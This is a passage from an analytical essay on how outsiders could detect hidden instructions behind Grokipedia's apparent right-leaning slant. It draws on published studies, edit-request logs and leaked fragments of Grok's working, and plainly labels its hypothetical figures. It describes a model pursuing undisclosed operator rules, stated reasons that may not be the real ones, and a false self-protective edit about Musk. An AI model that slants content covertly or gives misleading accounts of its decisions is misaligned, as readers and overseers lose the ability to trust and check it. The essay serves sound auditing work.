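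2. The auditor has the same model write each article 19 more times from those materials.
3. The auditor adds the published article to the 19 new ones and uses embeddings to calculate how similar each of the 20 texts is, on average, to the other 19.
4. The auditor counts how often the published article is the least similar of the 20.

If xAI has supplied everything that shaped the article, the published version is one more attempt by the same system, and it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the odd one out. Over 30 articles, that should happen about 1.5 times. If it happened 12 times, the odds against coincidence would be more than 100 million to one, and something that xAI left out must have affected the articles. That might be another rule, a later edit or a different setting.

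A good result would be weaker evidence, because a hidden rule that changed a word or two per article would barely affect the similarities. The auditor could look for such rules by running mirrored test articles both under the published prompt and on the live system. If only the live system favoured one party, the published prompt would be incomplete.

### What the law requires

No US or EU rule seems to oblige xAI to publish Grokipedia's instructions. President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* comes closest in subject. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into the language models that federal agencies buy, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt or providing other documentation. The order applies only to what the government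 buys, so it could cover the Grok models that agencies use, but not Grokipedia, which xAI publishes for everyone.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Grokipedia is probably much too small. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits worldwide in June 2026. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues describe these as narrowly defined around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, so a slanted biography would not qualify.

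## Whether an instruction caused the slant

No law makes xAI open its records, so outsiders have to infer why Grokipedia leans right from its articles and from experiments on other systems. An editorial rule, Grok's training and the web pages it used could each explain the slant. So could machine rewriting itself, if any model would have given the same articles the same slant.

A political decision at xAI could have led to more than one of these. In June 2025 Musk asked users of X for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. According to PolitiFact, the replies included claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. If xAI trained Grok on replies like these, somebody chose to shift its politics without writing an editorial rule.

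The slant could plausibly come from Grok's sources too. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted unreliable sites among the citations in Grok's articles. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) reports one published article that contains traces of Grok's calls to outside tools and another that blends three men named Martin Schmidt. Grok evidently writes at least partly from what its searches return.

### Stretching the spectrum

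The pattern of a slant can still point to some causes over others. Koch and Posztos provide the most detailed evidence on Grokipedia's pattern. They compared its biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to the current Congress, with Wikipedia's.

They used a classifier called Political DEBATE, which estimates the probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average conservative probability over all its sentences minus the average liberal probability. A positive lean means the author seems more conservative than liberal.

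Their example is Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a doctor can detect a fetal heartbeat. Each encyclopedia reports this in one sentence, but Grokipedia's begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. Most sentences differ much less. DeWine's whole biography has a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, close to the Republican averages of 0.053 and 0.180.

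In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and the average shift was 0.126. Of 590 Democratic biographies, 53% were further right, and the average shift was 0.001. When Koch and Posztos collected the same articles again in November, the averages were 0.125 and 0.000, although xAI seems to have rewritten much of the site in March. If the slant had built up through small edits, it would probably not have returned to the same size after a mass rewrite. I would therefore look for the main cause in what stayed the same, which could be the model's tendencies, its usual sources or a standing rule.

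In Republican biographies, Grok raised the probability of a conservative author by 0.129 and of a liberal one by only 0.002. In Democratic biographies, it raised them by 0.044 and 0.043, so the two increases nearly cancel out in the Democrats' average.

To find out which Democrats moved which way, Koch and Posztos used DW-NOMINATE, a score that places members of Congress from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) by how they vote. It was available for 1,022 of the politicians. For each additional point on that scale, the lean of a biography rises by 0.210 on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia, or about twice as steeply. The shift from one encyclopedia to the other follows the line

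shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

which gives these values:

| Voting score | Expected shift in lean |
|---|---|
| −0.6 (very liberal) | −0.069 |
| −0.3 | −0.001 |
| 0 | 0.067 |
| 0.3 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 (very conservative) | 0.203 |

Grokipedia's biographies of very liberal politicians read as if a more liberal author had written them. A rule favouring Republicans should have the opposite effect. A model following it would praise Republicans and criticise Democrats, and both would make the author look conservative. Every biography would move right, and those of the most liberal Democrats might well move furthest. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party, perhaps because Grok writes about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

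This is good evidence against the simplest kind of partisan rule. But the stretch is lopsided. A politician at 0.6 moves about three times as far right as one at −0.6 moves left, and the line crosses zero at about −0.3, near the middle of the Democratic Party. A stretch plus a push to the right fits the numbers at least as well as a stretch alone. The apparent size of the push depends on treating a voting score of 0 as the centre, which it may not be. Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia penalises socially liberal politicians, which is hard to reconcile with a writer who takes every subject's side. But they studied politicians from governments around the world, and an article can sound liberal without portraying its liberal subject favourably.

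Koch and Posztos also looked for signs of Musk's own interests. His political action committee, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 on each of 27 sampled Republicans' races in 2024 or 2026. Their biographies shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072). Grokipedia also didn't edit the Musk-backed Republicans' articles more often during the campaign. So there is no sign that xAI gave Musk's candidates special treatment, although the test was too small to rule out an extra shift of up to half the usual Republican one. The test also can't detect a rule that favours conservatives in general.

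Koch and Posztos give three limits. The classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions, and Wikipedia's own slope of 0.210 suggests that the classifier responds to descriptions. An article with more detail about DeWine's record on abortion could score further right and still be fair. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because the slope was still about twice as steep among the pairs of articles closest in length. The voting scores cover only members of Congress, so they leave out 592 of the politicians. Koch and Posztos also didn't test whether other language models would write the biographies the same way, which is the most important limit for judging the cause.

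### What models change when nobody asks them to

Models do change the meaning of texts they have been told only to reword. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. They asked for a paraphrase, or for a version for newspaper readers or patients, and had another model judge whether the new sentence expressed more or less certainty than the original.

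Simple paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model. Rewriting for a newspaper changed up to 75%. Most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had offered lung disease as a possible explanation for a shadowless area on an X-ray, and the paraphrase stated it as the explanation. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but didn't remove it. People judging the same kind of sentences often disagreed, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the model used as a judge matched the human consensus better than the average person did.

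Extra certainty doesn't favour a party, but it might make conservatives sound more conservative and liberals more liberal. For example, a model might turn "has generally opposed abortion" into "is a staunch opponent of abortion", and do the same to supporters of abortion rights. This is a guess, since Belem and colleagues didn't test political biographies, but the effect would account for part of the pattern in Grokipedia without any political instruction.

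In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) were able to compare models' revisions with human ones. The human revisions came from 86 students who wrote essays about self-driving cars in 2021 and revised them after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions. All three models changed it more, and mostly toward support for self-driving cars.

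This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". Some of the expert's comments concerned content, so the models had mixed instructions, but the students had worked from the same comments. Models from three companies evidently share some tendencies, and an auditor who compared Grok only with human editors could mistake a shared tendency for one specific to Grok.

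Asking for neutrality doesn't prevent unrequested changes either. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested how well models apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. When the models rewrote biased passages, they removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors hadn't. They were worse at recognising bias, with 64% accuracy against 50% for guessing. Some models labelled too much text as biased and others too little. Yet paid reviewers usually found the models' rewrites more neutral than the editors'. Grok could therefore have followed a neutral instruction, pleased most readers and still slanted the text in a way that nobody at xAI chose.

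The best evidence that language models' usual habits don't explain Grokipedia's slant comes from news summaries. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles, produced by the AI tools in three web browsers. The summaries were less slanted than the original for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, while only 2.6% of neutral articles got a slanted summary. If models normally reduce slant, a model that makes Republican biographies sound more conservative is behaving unusually.

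But a summary leaves material out, while Grok mostly adds material. The browsers may also have their own hidden instructions. Microsoft Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while the other two browsers treated the sides about equally. Xia and colleagues can't show whether Edge's uneven treatment comes from its model or from Microsoft's instructions.

Models do worse when they have to combine several sources, which is closer to Grok's task. *When Bigger Isn't Better* had models summarize politically balanced sets of news articles. Summaries by the smaller of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models leaned left most often, and those by Meta's Llama 3 models leaned right about half the time. The choice of model alone can therefore tilt a text in either direction.

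### What instructions change

Tests of the Grok chatbot provide direct evidence that instructions matter. *The New York Times* put its 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface, which let the reporters use system prompts from different dates. They could also compare the results with a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without those prompts. The Decoder reports that this version's answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. It concludes that the public chatbot's slant came from deliberate editorial choices, which is hard to dispute because most of the slant disappeared without the prompts.

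The speed of the changes also suggests that an instruction caused the slant. On 8 July 2025 Grok answered that there were "potentially infinite" genders, and by 11 July its answers described that idea as "subjective fluff". A company can edit a prompt in minutes, but it would struggle to retrain and test a large model in three days.

However, the prompts didn't push every answer the way Musk wanted, since answers on social issues moved left. The answers that moved right were mainly on government and the economy, so the gap between subjects grew. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that an update just after Grok's antisemitic posts in July moved its answers sharply left, until xAI reversed it days later. An auditor who finds a slant therefore can't assume that the instruction behind it called for a slant in the same direction.

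Answering a survey question is also a different task from writing an encyclopedia. Saeed and Razniewski came closer to Grokipedia's situation by having three models, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, write encyclopedia articles under three sets of instructions. One was to write neutrally and base the article on evidence. A left-leaning set included "Foreground issues of structural inequality and marginalized perspectives", and a conservative set began "Emphasize institutional continuity, traditional values, and established social order."

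The researchers then counted words from fixed lists. Averaged over the three models, words critical of colonialism, such as "exploitation" and "plunder", appeared 3.5 times per 1,000 words under the left-leaning instruction and 2.1 times under the conservative one in articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. The paper's headline gap of 5.6 comes from one of the strongest individual comparisons. In articles on the American civil rights movement, the left-leaning versions gave more space to Malcolm X and grassroots organisers, while the conservative ones gave more to presidents and Congress. The instructions made almost no difference in articles on quantum physics.

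The share of checkable claims that were true differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between instructions, so a few lines of instruction can change an encyclopedia's political slant while leaving its accuracy about the same. The effect was concentrated in contested subjects, and so is Grokipedia's slant, though training or sources could also produce that pattern.

Saeed and Razniewski didn't test Grok, and the models they did test wrote from memory instead of rewriting an existing article. Sun, Xu and Li (2026) tested rewriting in *Beyond Similarity*. They asked two models, with and without rules drawn from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, to fix 107 sentences that Wikipedia's editors had discussed as possible violations of that policy.

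| Model | Violations fixed without the rules | Fixed with all the rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 32.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.5% | 62.6% |

The two models differed by 26 percentage points without the rules and by less than one with them. The rules affected Qwen far more than DeepSeek, so an auditor can't measure an instruction's effect on one model and subtract the same amount from another's results. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar dependence on the model when it assigned models different personas. A large Qwen model's answers spread over 37% of a standard map of political views, compared with 14% for a smaller one.

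### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would separate these causes for Grokipedia. In that experiment, Grok and other models would rewrite the same source articles under both neutral and slanted instructions.

An auditor could start with 200 Wikipedia biographies of politicians from both parties, in the versions that Grok probably read, with a fixed set of sources for each. Grok and three models from other companies would rewrite every biography five times under each of these instructions:

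1. Rewrite the article for an encyclopedia without changing its balance.
2. Remove what is false, correct what is half true and add missing context, as Musk described the task in public.
3. Favour conservative politicians and be sceptical of liberal ones.
4. Describe each politician as the politician's supporters would.

That makes 16,000 rewrites, which is well within reach of a university department. The auditor would score them with the classifier that Koch and Posztos used and calculate a slope against voting records for each model and instruction. Wikipedia's 0.210 and Grokipedia's 0.437 would be the points of comparison. (Mirrored test articles would give tighter control over the input, but real politicians have published Grokipedia articles to compare with.)

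| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| All the models reach a slope near 0.437 under the neutral instruction | Machine rewriting stretches the spectrum by itself |
| Only Grok does | The cause is in Grok's training |
| Grok does so only under Musk's public description | The announced task is enough, and there is no need to suppose a hidden political rule |
| Grok does so only under a slanted instruction | xAI probably used a rule with a similar effect, unless the sources or later edits explain the difference |

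I expect the third instruction, to favour conservatives, would move most biographies right, while the fourth, about supporters, would spread them further apart on the political spectrum. If so, the published pattern would fit the fourth better. Even a perfect match would show only that such an instruction could have produced Grokipedia.

The auditor shouldn't rely on a model alone to check whether the rewrites preserved the meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" becoming "always", and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. The models wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding text had also been reworded. One approved a passage while describing its change as "minor". A short checklist of things to look for, including frequency and certainty, removed nearly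 all the errors for three of the four models. Grok rewords almost everything in the articles that matter most, so a model checking its rewrites without such a checklist would probably miss many changes in meaning.

### Dividing DeWine's shift

DeWine's biography can show how the results would be used. Its lean rose from 0.056 on Wikipedia to 0.182 on Grokipedia, a shift of 0.126. Suppose that Grok's rewrites under the neutral instruction had an average lean of 0.100, a number invented for this example. Then

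0.100 − 0.056 = 0.044

would be the model's habit, and

0.182 − 0.100 = 0.082

would remain for rules, sources or later edits. About a third of the shift would have happened without any political instruction.

Two more hypothetical measurements would further separate the causes of the slant. Neutral rewrites by the other models would show how much of the habit is common to machine rewriting in general. A neutral rewrite in which Grok read the sources cited in the Grokipedia article, instead of the fixed set, would show how much the sources contribute.

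| Version of DeWine's biography | Lean | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (measured) | 0.056 | |
| Other models, neutral instruction (invented) | 0.085 | 0.029 from machine rewriting in general |
| Grok, neutral instruction (invented) | 0.100 | 0.015 from Grok's own habits |
| Grok, neutral instruction, Grokipedia's sources (invented) | 0.140 | 0.040 from the sources |
| Grokipedia (measured) | 0.182 | 0.042 from rules or later edits |

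The 0.040 from the sources might still be the result of a rule, if xAI had told Grok which websites to trust. The effects of the sources and a rule also may not simply add. Suppose either alone would raise the neutral rewrite's lean by 0.020, but together they raise it by the full 0.082, because the rule tells Grok to believe the most partisan pages. An auditor who added the sources first would attribute 0.020 to them and 0.062 to the rule. Adding the rule first would reverse the two figures. In this case, 0.042 of the shift needed both.

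A single biography is also weak evidence, because Grok's neutral rewrites of DeWine's would vary between attempts. The auditor would have to average the division over many politicians, separately for liberals and conservatives, because one combined average would hide the stretch.

Grok's behavior also varies by version. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 in conversations about abortion. Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Grokipedia's readers don't know which version wrote DeWine's article, so an experiment on today's Grok could measure a tendency that version didn't have.

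## What edit requests and decision records reveal about the rules

If somebody ran that experiment and Grok reproduced Grokipedia's slant only when told to favour conservatives, readers could infer that xAI had probably used some such instruction, but they still wouldn't know what the instruction was. "Favour conservatives", "distrust the mainstream press" and "let people explain their own motives" could all push Republican biographies to the right, and the public would judge xAI very differently for each.

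Whether outsiders can work out a model's rule depends a good deal on which cases they can see. One argument for optimism is that a model applying one rule to thousands of cases has to leave regularities, and Ruwiki's edits revealed much of its policy. One argument against this is that any set of cases fits many different rules. Finished articles are poor evidence, and Grokipedia's edit queue, the public list of suggested changes with Grok's decision on each, is much better.

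### Why decisions are better evidence than articles

If a politician's Grokipedia article doesn't contain the label "far-right", Grok may have a rule against the label, or it may have read no source that used it. If a reader then asks Grok to add the label, citing three newspaper reports that use it, and Grok refuses, missing information can no longer explain the omission.

An edit request is also much like a small experiment. The auditor knows the old passage, the proposed change and the sources submitted with it. The outcome is a yes or a no, so scoring it doesn't require a classifier. Grok also gives a written reason. Accepted requests matter as much as rejected ones because auditors can compare them. If Grok refuses a label for one politician but accepts it for another on similar evidence, any difference between the cases is a clue to the rule.

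However, the inferred rule would apply to reviewing changes. xAI may give Grok a separate prompt for that, so the rule that shaped the original draft could be different.

Researchers collected these records within weeks of the launch by querying the site's servers page by page. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* covers all 13,116 edits proposed up to 24 November 2025, by 4,506 authors on 4,730 pages. Each record includes the date, the suggested change and Grok's feedback. Only 104 of the requests are dated 4 to 13 November. The researchers suggest that xAI may have restricted the feature to some contributors for a while, or that the system registered those days' requests late.

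They used the records to study who edits which pages, not what Grok accepts or why. Their results could still help an auditor plan a study of Grok's decisions. Grokipedia's contributors concentrated on Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, COVID-19 and climate change, while Wikipedia's editors followed that month's deaths and appointments. Grokipedia's edit requests therefore cluster in subjects where a political rule would apply most often. But they cover only about one Grokipedia page in 185, and contributors, not an auditor, chose what to request.

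That choice makes simple acceptance rates misleading. In this invented example, Grok treats both parties exactly alike:

| | Requests that favour Republicans | Requests that favour Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Well sourced | 64 of 80 accepted (80%) | 32 of 40 accepted (80%) |
| Poorly sourced | 4 of 20 accepted (20%) | 12 of 60 accepted (20%) |
| All | 68 of 100 accepted (68%) | 44 of 100 accepted (44%) |

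The 24-point gap comes entirely from the quality of the requests. The same effect could hide a real preference if the party that Grok disfavoured had more careful supporters. An auditor has to compare requests of similar quality, preferably after someone has rated the sources without seeing Grok's decisions.

### Grok's suggestions to itself

In the Tow Center's analysis, which CJR published in February 2026, Grok had accepted 70% of people's suggestions and about two-thirds of its own. Its own suggestions jumped in December and soon outnumbered everyone else's. In the larger set of records that DiResta and Robertson later collected, two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had filed 57.8% of all requests.

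Similar acceptance rates for Grok's own suggestions and its readers' don't show that it judges both by the same standard, because Grok and its readers may suggest different kinds of changes. Acceptance rates also don't measure what Grok proposes, which a rule can affect too. If Grok proposed 300 criticisms of Democrats and 100 of Republicans, and then accepted two-thirds of each, the articles would gain 200 criticisms of Democrats and about 67 of Republicans, and an auditor who examined only the acceptance rates would miss the difference.

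In one of CJR's examples, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him. It did so on 31 January 2026, the day after the release of a new batch that mentioned Musk several times. The error is alarming, but this one case is weak evidence of a rule to protect Musk. A false post on X would also explain it, since CJR found that Grok Editor's proposals seem to draw on trending topics and daily news there. CJR doesn't report whether Grok accepted the change.

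The other example includes a decision and a reason. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters because of what she called his "sexually exploitative rhetoric". Grok proposed adding this to her article, then rejected the proposal. It wrote that the addition would favour "minor interpersonal conflict over empirical substance" and dilute the article with "transient social media engagement".

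A human editor might well have made the same decision. But the case fits several rules:

- Leave out minor quarrels, whoever is involved.
- Leave out stories that are mainly popular on social media.
- Leave out accusations against conservative broadcasters.
- Leave out anything that makes a Democrat look principled.

It isn't clear which side the decision helped, because some readers would have thought better of Ocasio-Cortez for refusing the interview and others would have thought her petty. To tell which rule Grok followed, an auditor would need similar cases, such as a Republican who refused an interview with a liberal host in equally harsh terms. If Grok included that quarrel in the Republican's article, that would be evidence against the rule about minor quarrels.

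### Instructions that leaked into articles

Grok occasionally leaves some of its working in a finished article, which seems to offer more direct evidence of its rules. 404 Media found "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki" on the page about the Spanish Wikipedia, and *Grokipedia mockery, pt. 2* quotes a similar phrase from the article on Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas. After a sentence about one of Paxton's elections, Grok writes "No, don't cite wiki. Remove that", followed by an instruction to rephrase and a second version of the sentence.

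The same prohibition appears in two unrelated articles, so it is less likely to be an isolated slip. This suggests that Grok was checking its drafts against a ban on citing Wikipedia as it wrote. The articles don't show who imposed the ban or how it was worded. "Don't cite wiki" could be a line from a prompt, Grok's summary of a longer instruction, or a habit from training.

The ban has an obvious non-political motive, because an encyclopedia marketed as an alternative to Wikipedia would look foolish citing it. The Paxton passage also shows a sentence before and after the correction. In the first version, he had "maintained support" among a Republican-leaning electorate despite an indictment for securities fraud. The second version described the charges as felonies and his win as having "prevailed narrowly". Grok's correction didn't soften the passage in the Republican's favour, though a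 single sentence is weak evidence.

An auditor can check how strictly Grok followed the ban. Triedman and Mantzarlis published a full copy of Grokipedia's text from the last days of October 2025 alongside their paper, *What did Elon change?* The auditor could count the references to Wikipedia in that copy and sort them by whether they have a working link. This would show whether Grok consistently avoided the source, only the link, or neither.

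Leaks like these are rare, and they are an unrepresentative sample of Grok's rules. They seem to occur when Grok writes a note about having broken a rule and fails to delete the note. A rule that Grok always follows would never leak this way, so the absence of a leaked political instruction is almost no evidence that none exists.

### A suspected topic rule that wasn't one

In the summer of 2026, some Grokipedia edit requests had been "in review" for more than six weeks, whereas the median suggestion in the site's first months had received a decision in roughly three minutes. The delay made DiResta and Robertson wonder at first whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics. Their investigation is the best example so far of outsiders using Grokipedia's own records to test a suspected rule.

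If Grok were holding back only sensitive edits, it should have approved a routine factual update, so the researchers submitted one. SpaceX had sold shares to the public for the first time on 12 June, and Grokipedia had not added this to the company's article. Their request stayed in review, as did other users' requests for the same change, some of which had been waiting since the day after the sale.

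That result is evidence against a rule about sensitive topics but doesn't disprove it, because a rule that delayed edits about Musk's businesses, which include SpaceX, would have held up the same request. Telling the two rules apart required pages of many kinds.

DiResta and Robertson next looked at popular pages, where any remaining activity seemed most likely. Grokipedia gives view counts for individual pages but no overall ranking. However, its search box suggests the most-viewed pages with a given word in the title, so they searched for each of the 10,000 words that appear most often in the titles of 5.9 million pages and collected more than 300,000 pages.

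On the page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 edits on 24 April, the day users submitted them. Every later request was still waiting. Requests had also stalled on the largest political pages of both parties and on the page of a second-division football club. Across the 34,519 pages with at least one request, which had received 225,496 requests, there were no decisions from the previous three months. The number of decisions per week had dropped to practically zero after 25 April.

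They also tested two less sinister explanations. Spam might have overwhelmed the system, but 97% of the requests were tagged as factual updates, and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those until it stopped making decisions. The tag describes a request's type, not its quality, so the sudden stop is stronger evidence against this explanation, because spam would more plausibly have slowed decisions than ended them everywhere at once.

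The other possibility was that only the public list had stopped updating while Grok kept changing articles. To check, DiResta and Robertson compared copies of about 480 Grokipedia pages that the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had saved both before and after 24 April. The body text of every page was the same in both copies.

A general halt explained the delays without any rule about topics. Someone who had examined only abortion, immigration and Donald Trump would have found hundreds of unanswered requests and could easily have reported political censorship, because they would not have had the football club for comparison. An auditor who suspects a rule about some subjects needs to collect just as many records on subjects where the rule shouldn't apply.

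As outsiders, DiResta and Robertson could establish that reviewing had stopped, but not why. The two automated accounts stopped filing suggestions in stages between March and mid-April, before the queue froze, which suggests that the shutdown began inside xAI. One frequent contributor wrote on X that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end. Meanwhile, people kept submitting about 216 requests a week, and 13,002 were waiting by the time of the report.

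### Records that change afterwards

A second fault in the queue matters more for anyone trying to infer a rule. After the rewrite of 14 March 2026, the logging system could no longer find the passages that users had marked, so it relabelled many old approvals as rejections and gave the reason "Highlighted section not found".

DiResta and Robertson caught this by comparing the live site with the Tow Center's earlier copy of the records. During launch week, users suggested ten edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The Tow Center's copy lists all ten as approved by Grok, but the live site later showed nine of them as rejected, although their contents seemed to be in the article. Grok's acceptance rate for these edits was therefore 10% according to the live log, when it had actually been 100%.

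If this had happened evenly across the site, it would only have made Grok look stricter than it was. But when Grok first built the encyclopedia, it rewrote political and historical articles far more heavily than those on biology or computing. If the March rewrite followed the same pattern, more requests on political pages would have lost their passages, and a researcher who downloaded the log in May would have found that Grok rejected political edits unusually often. That would look very much like an editorial rule, but it would be a side effect of how the site stores highlights.

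An auditor can remove every request with that error message, but this also removes many genuine approvals. Saving the records at the time is better. The Tow Center built its collection from a live feed of edits that was still working on 12 January 2026 but returned an error page by 5 March, so nobody can repeat the collection from that feed. If no early copy of a record exists, the auditor can look for the proposed text in the article. Finding it suggests that Grok made the edit, unless the rewrite added the same fact independently.

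Grokipedia began updating again in late September. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, a short blog post from that week, Camestros Felapton (2026) noted that the site now recorded deaths since April, including the actor Sam Neill's, and listed Andy Burnham as prime minister instead of mayor of Greater Manchester. Errors were still common on less prominent pages. IT之家 also reported that the site was accepting edits again.

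Those corrections don't show that Grok is reviewing requests as it did before, because it could have updated the articles from its own searches. xAI may also have used the five months to change the model, the reviewing prompt or both. An auditor should therefore treat the decisions made before 14 March, between 14 March and the halt, and after the resumption as three separate sets, because a rule found in one may not apply to the others.

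If Grok has since decided the 13,002 requests in the backlog, an auditor could use them to test any rule worked out from earlier decisions. People wrote those requests before anybody outside xAI could know how the restarted system would behave, so they can't have adapted their suggestions to it.

### From a list of decisions to a rule

Reading through old decisions and finding a pattern is easy, and the pattern is often wrong. A rule worth believing should predict decisions that its author hasn't seen. Nobody appears to have published such a test for Grokipedia, but the records would allow one:

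1. Divide the requests into two groups, one for finding rules and one for testing them, and put the second group away.
2. Read the first group and write down a rule in words. It has to be precise enough that a stranger could use it to predict a decision.
3. Write down rival rules, including boring ones such as "accept any change with a reputable source".
4. Have people apply each rule to the second group without seeing what Grok decided.
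5. Count the correct predictions, paying most attention to requests on which the rules disagree.

In the first step, the auditor should keep all of a contributor's requests in the same group. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people filed 42.6% of all requests from humans, and that one of them filed more than 8,000. If that person's requests were in both groups, a rule might do well just by describing that person's habits.

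The score also has to be compared with a baseline. Before the halt, Grok approved 76.5% of factual updates, so predicting that it would approve every one would have been right about three-quarters of the time. A proposed political rule with 78% accuracy would barely improve on that, so it would explain almost nothing.

Prospect observes that Grokipedia treats what people publish about themselves as a valid primary source, so Musk's statements about his own motives can displace what the press has reported. This is a good candidate for a rule, which might read, "If a person and the press give different reasons for what the person did, use the person's reason." This own-account rule doesn't mention politics, and a libertarian, a socialist or a public relations firm could have written it.

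A partisan rule might be: "If accounts of a person's motives differ, use the one that is kinder to conservatives or harsher on liberals." The four past decisions considered here are invented.

| Request | Grok's decision |
|---|---|
| Replace a newspaper's claim that a Republican senator left a committee to escape an ethics inquiry with his statement that he wanted more time for farm policy | Accepted |
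| Replace a conservative radio host's account of why she left a station with a newspaper's report that the station had dismissed her | Rejected |
| Replace a newspaper's claim that a Republican mayor cancelled a parade out of spite with his statement that the city couldn't afford the policing | Accepted |
| Replace a Republican governor's stated reason for a veto with a newspaper's report that a donor had asked for it | Rejected |

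Both rules predict all four decisions, because every request concerns a conservative whose own account is also the kinder one. Even four hundred more requests like these wouldn't distinguish between the rules.

One new request can distinguish the own-account rule from the partisan rule. It repeats the newspaper claim and the statement about farm policy from the first request, but the senator is a Democrat. Grok should accept the request if it follows the own-account rule, but reject it and keep the ethics inquiry if it follows the partisan rule.

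Suppose that Grok rejects it. That is a point against the own-account rule, but Grok doesn't decide identical requests identically every time, so the auditor needs more cases on which the two rules disagree. Say that there are ten, that the partisan rule predicts eight of the decisions correctly and that the own-account rule predicts the other two. If Grok follows whichever rule it has 80% of the time, the decisions are

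(0.8 / 0.2)⁸⁻² = 4⁶ = 4,096

times as likely under the partisan rule as under the own-account rule. Ten well-chosen requests have done what four hundred badly chosen ones could not. (A rule that comes into play only rarely might take a very large search to find ten.)

The calculation assumes that the ten decisions are independent, and it compares only these two rules. A third might explain the decisions better. Perhaps Grok treats people who post on X as more credible, and the conservatives in the sample post there more. To test this, the auditor would look for requests about liberals who post often and conservatives who don't. The auditor needs new requests to test each new rule, because someone who tries fifty rules on the same decisions will probably find one that fits by luck.

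An auditor can't submit exactly mirrored requests to the live site without adding invented people or false motives to a public encyclopedia. The auditor can instead search existing records for similar real requests, or submit true, well-sourced changes about real politicians in similar situations. These pairs will never match perfectly, so the auditor needs more of them.

Success would give the auditor a description of how Grok decides, accurate enough for a politician's staff to know in advance which corrections are worth requesting. As with test articles, the auditor would still need xAI's internal logs to learn the instruction's exact words or to rule out that the pattern came from training instead.

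### Whether to believe Grok's reasons

Grok's feedback on each request may not reveal the rule it followed, even though the feedback often reads like a rule. A model's stated reason isn't always the real one, and an operator can tell a model that it needn't mention a rule, as xAI did in July 2025 in its published chatbot prompt.

Not every reason in the log comes from Grok's judgment of the request. "Highlighted section not found" was an error message that the logging system attached months after Grok had approved the edit.

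The feedback is still a useful source of candidate rules. In the Ocasio-Cortez case, Grok's stated objection was to minor interpersonal conflict. An auditor can test how well that objection predicts unseen decisions. People who don't know which party a request concerns could mark every request that involves a personal quarrel. If Grok rejects these requests at the same rate for both parties, that supports its explanation. If it mostly rejects them for one party, the explanation is at best incomplete, even if it sounds reasonable in each case.

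Resubmitting a request is a more direct check. When Grok refuses a change because the source is weak, the auditor can resubmit it with a stronger source and alter nothing else. If Grok accepts it, the source was probably the problem. If Grok now objects to the length, and then refuses a shorter version because the subject isn't important enough, the refusals probably have some cause other than the stated reasons.

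## Whether a rule that affects few articles can be found

The third dispute about outside auditing is over narrow rules, which concern a single person, company or event. Testing a suspected rule on unseen decisions works only if the rule comes up often. "Favour conservatives" would affect thousands of articles, but "Don't mention the owner's lawsuits" might affect twenty. Sceptics say that the effect of such a narrow rule is too small to show up in the averages on which most research on Grokipedia relies. Optimists answer that nobody needs averages to find it, because anyone can guess whom a company would want to protect.

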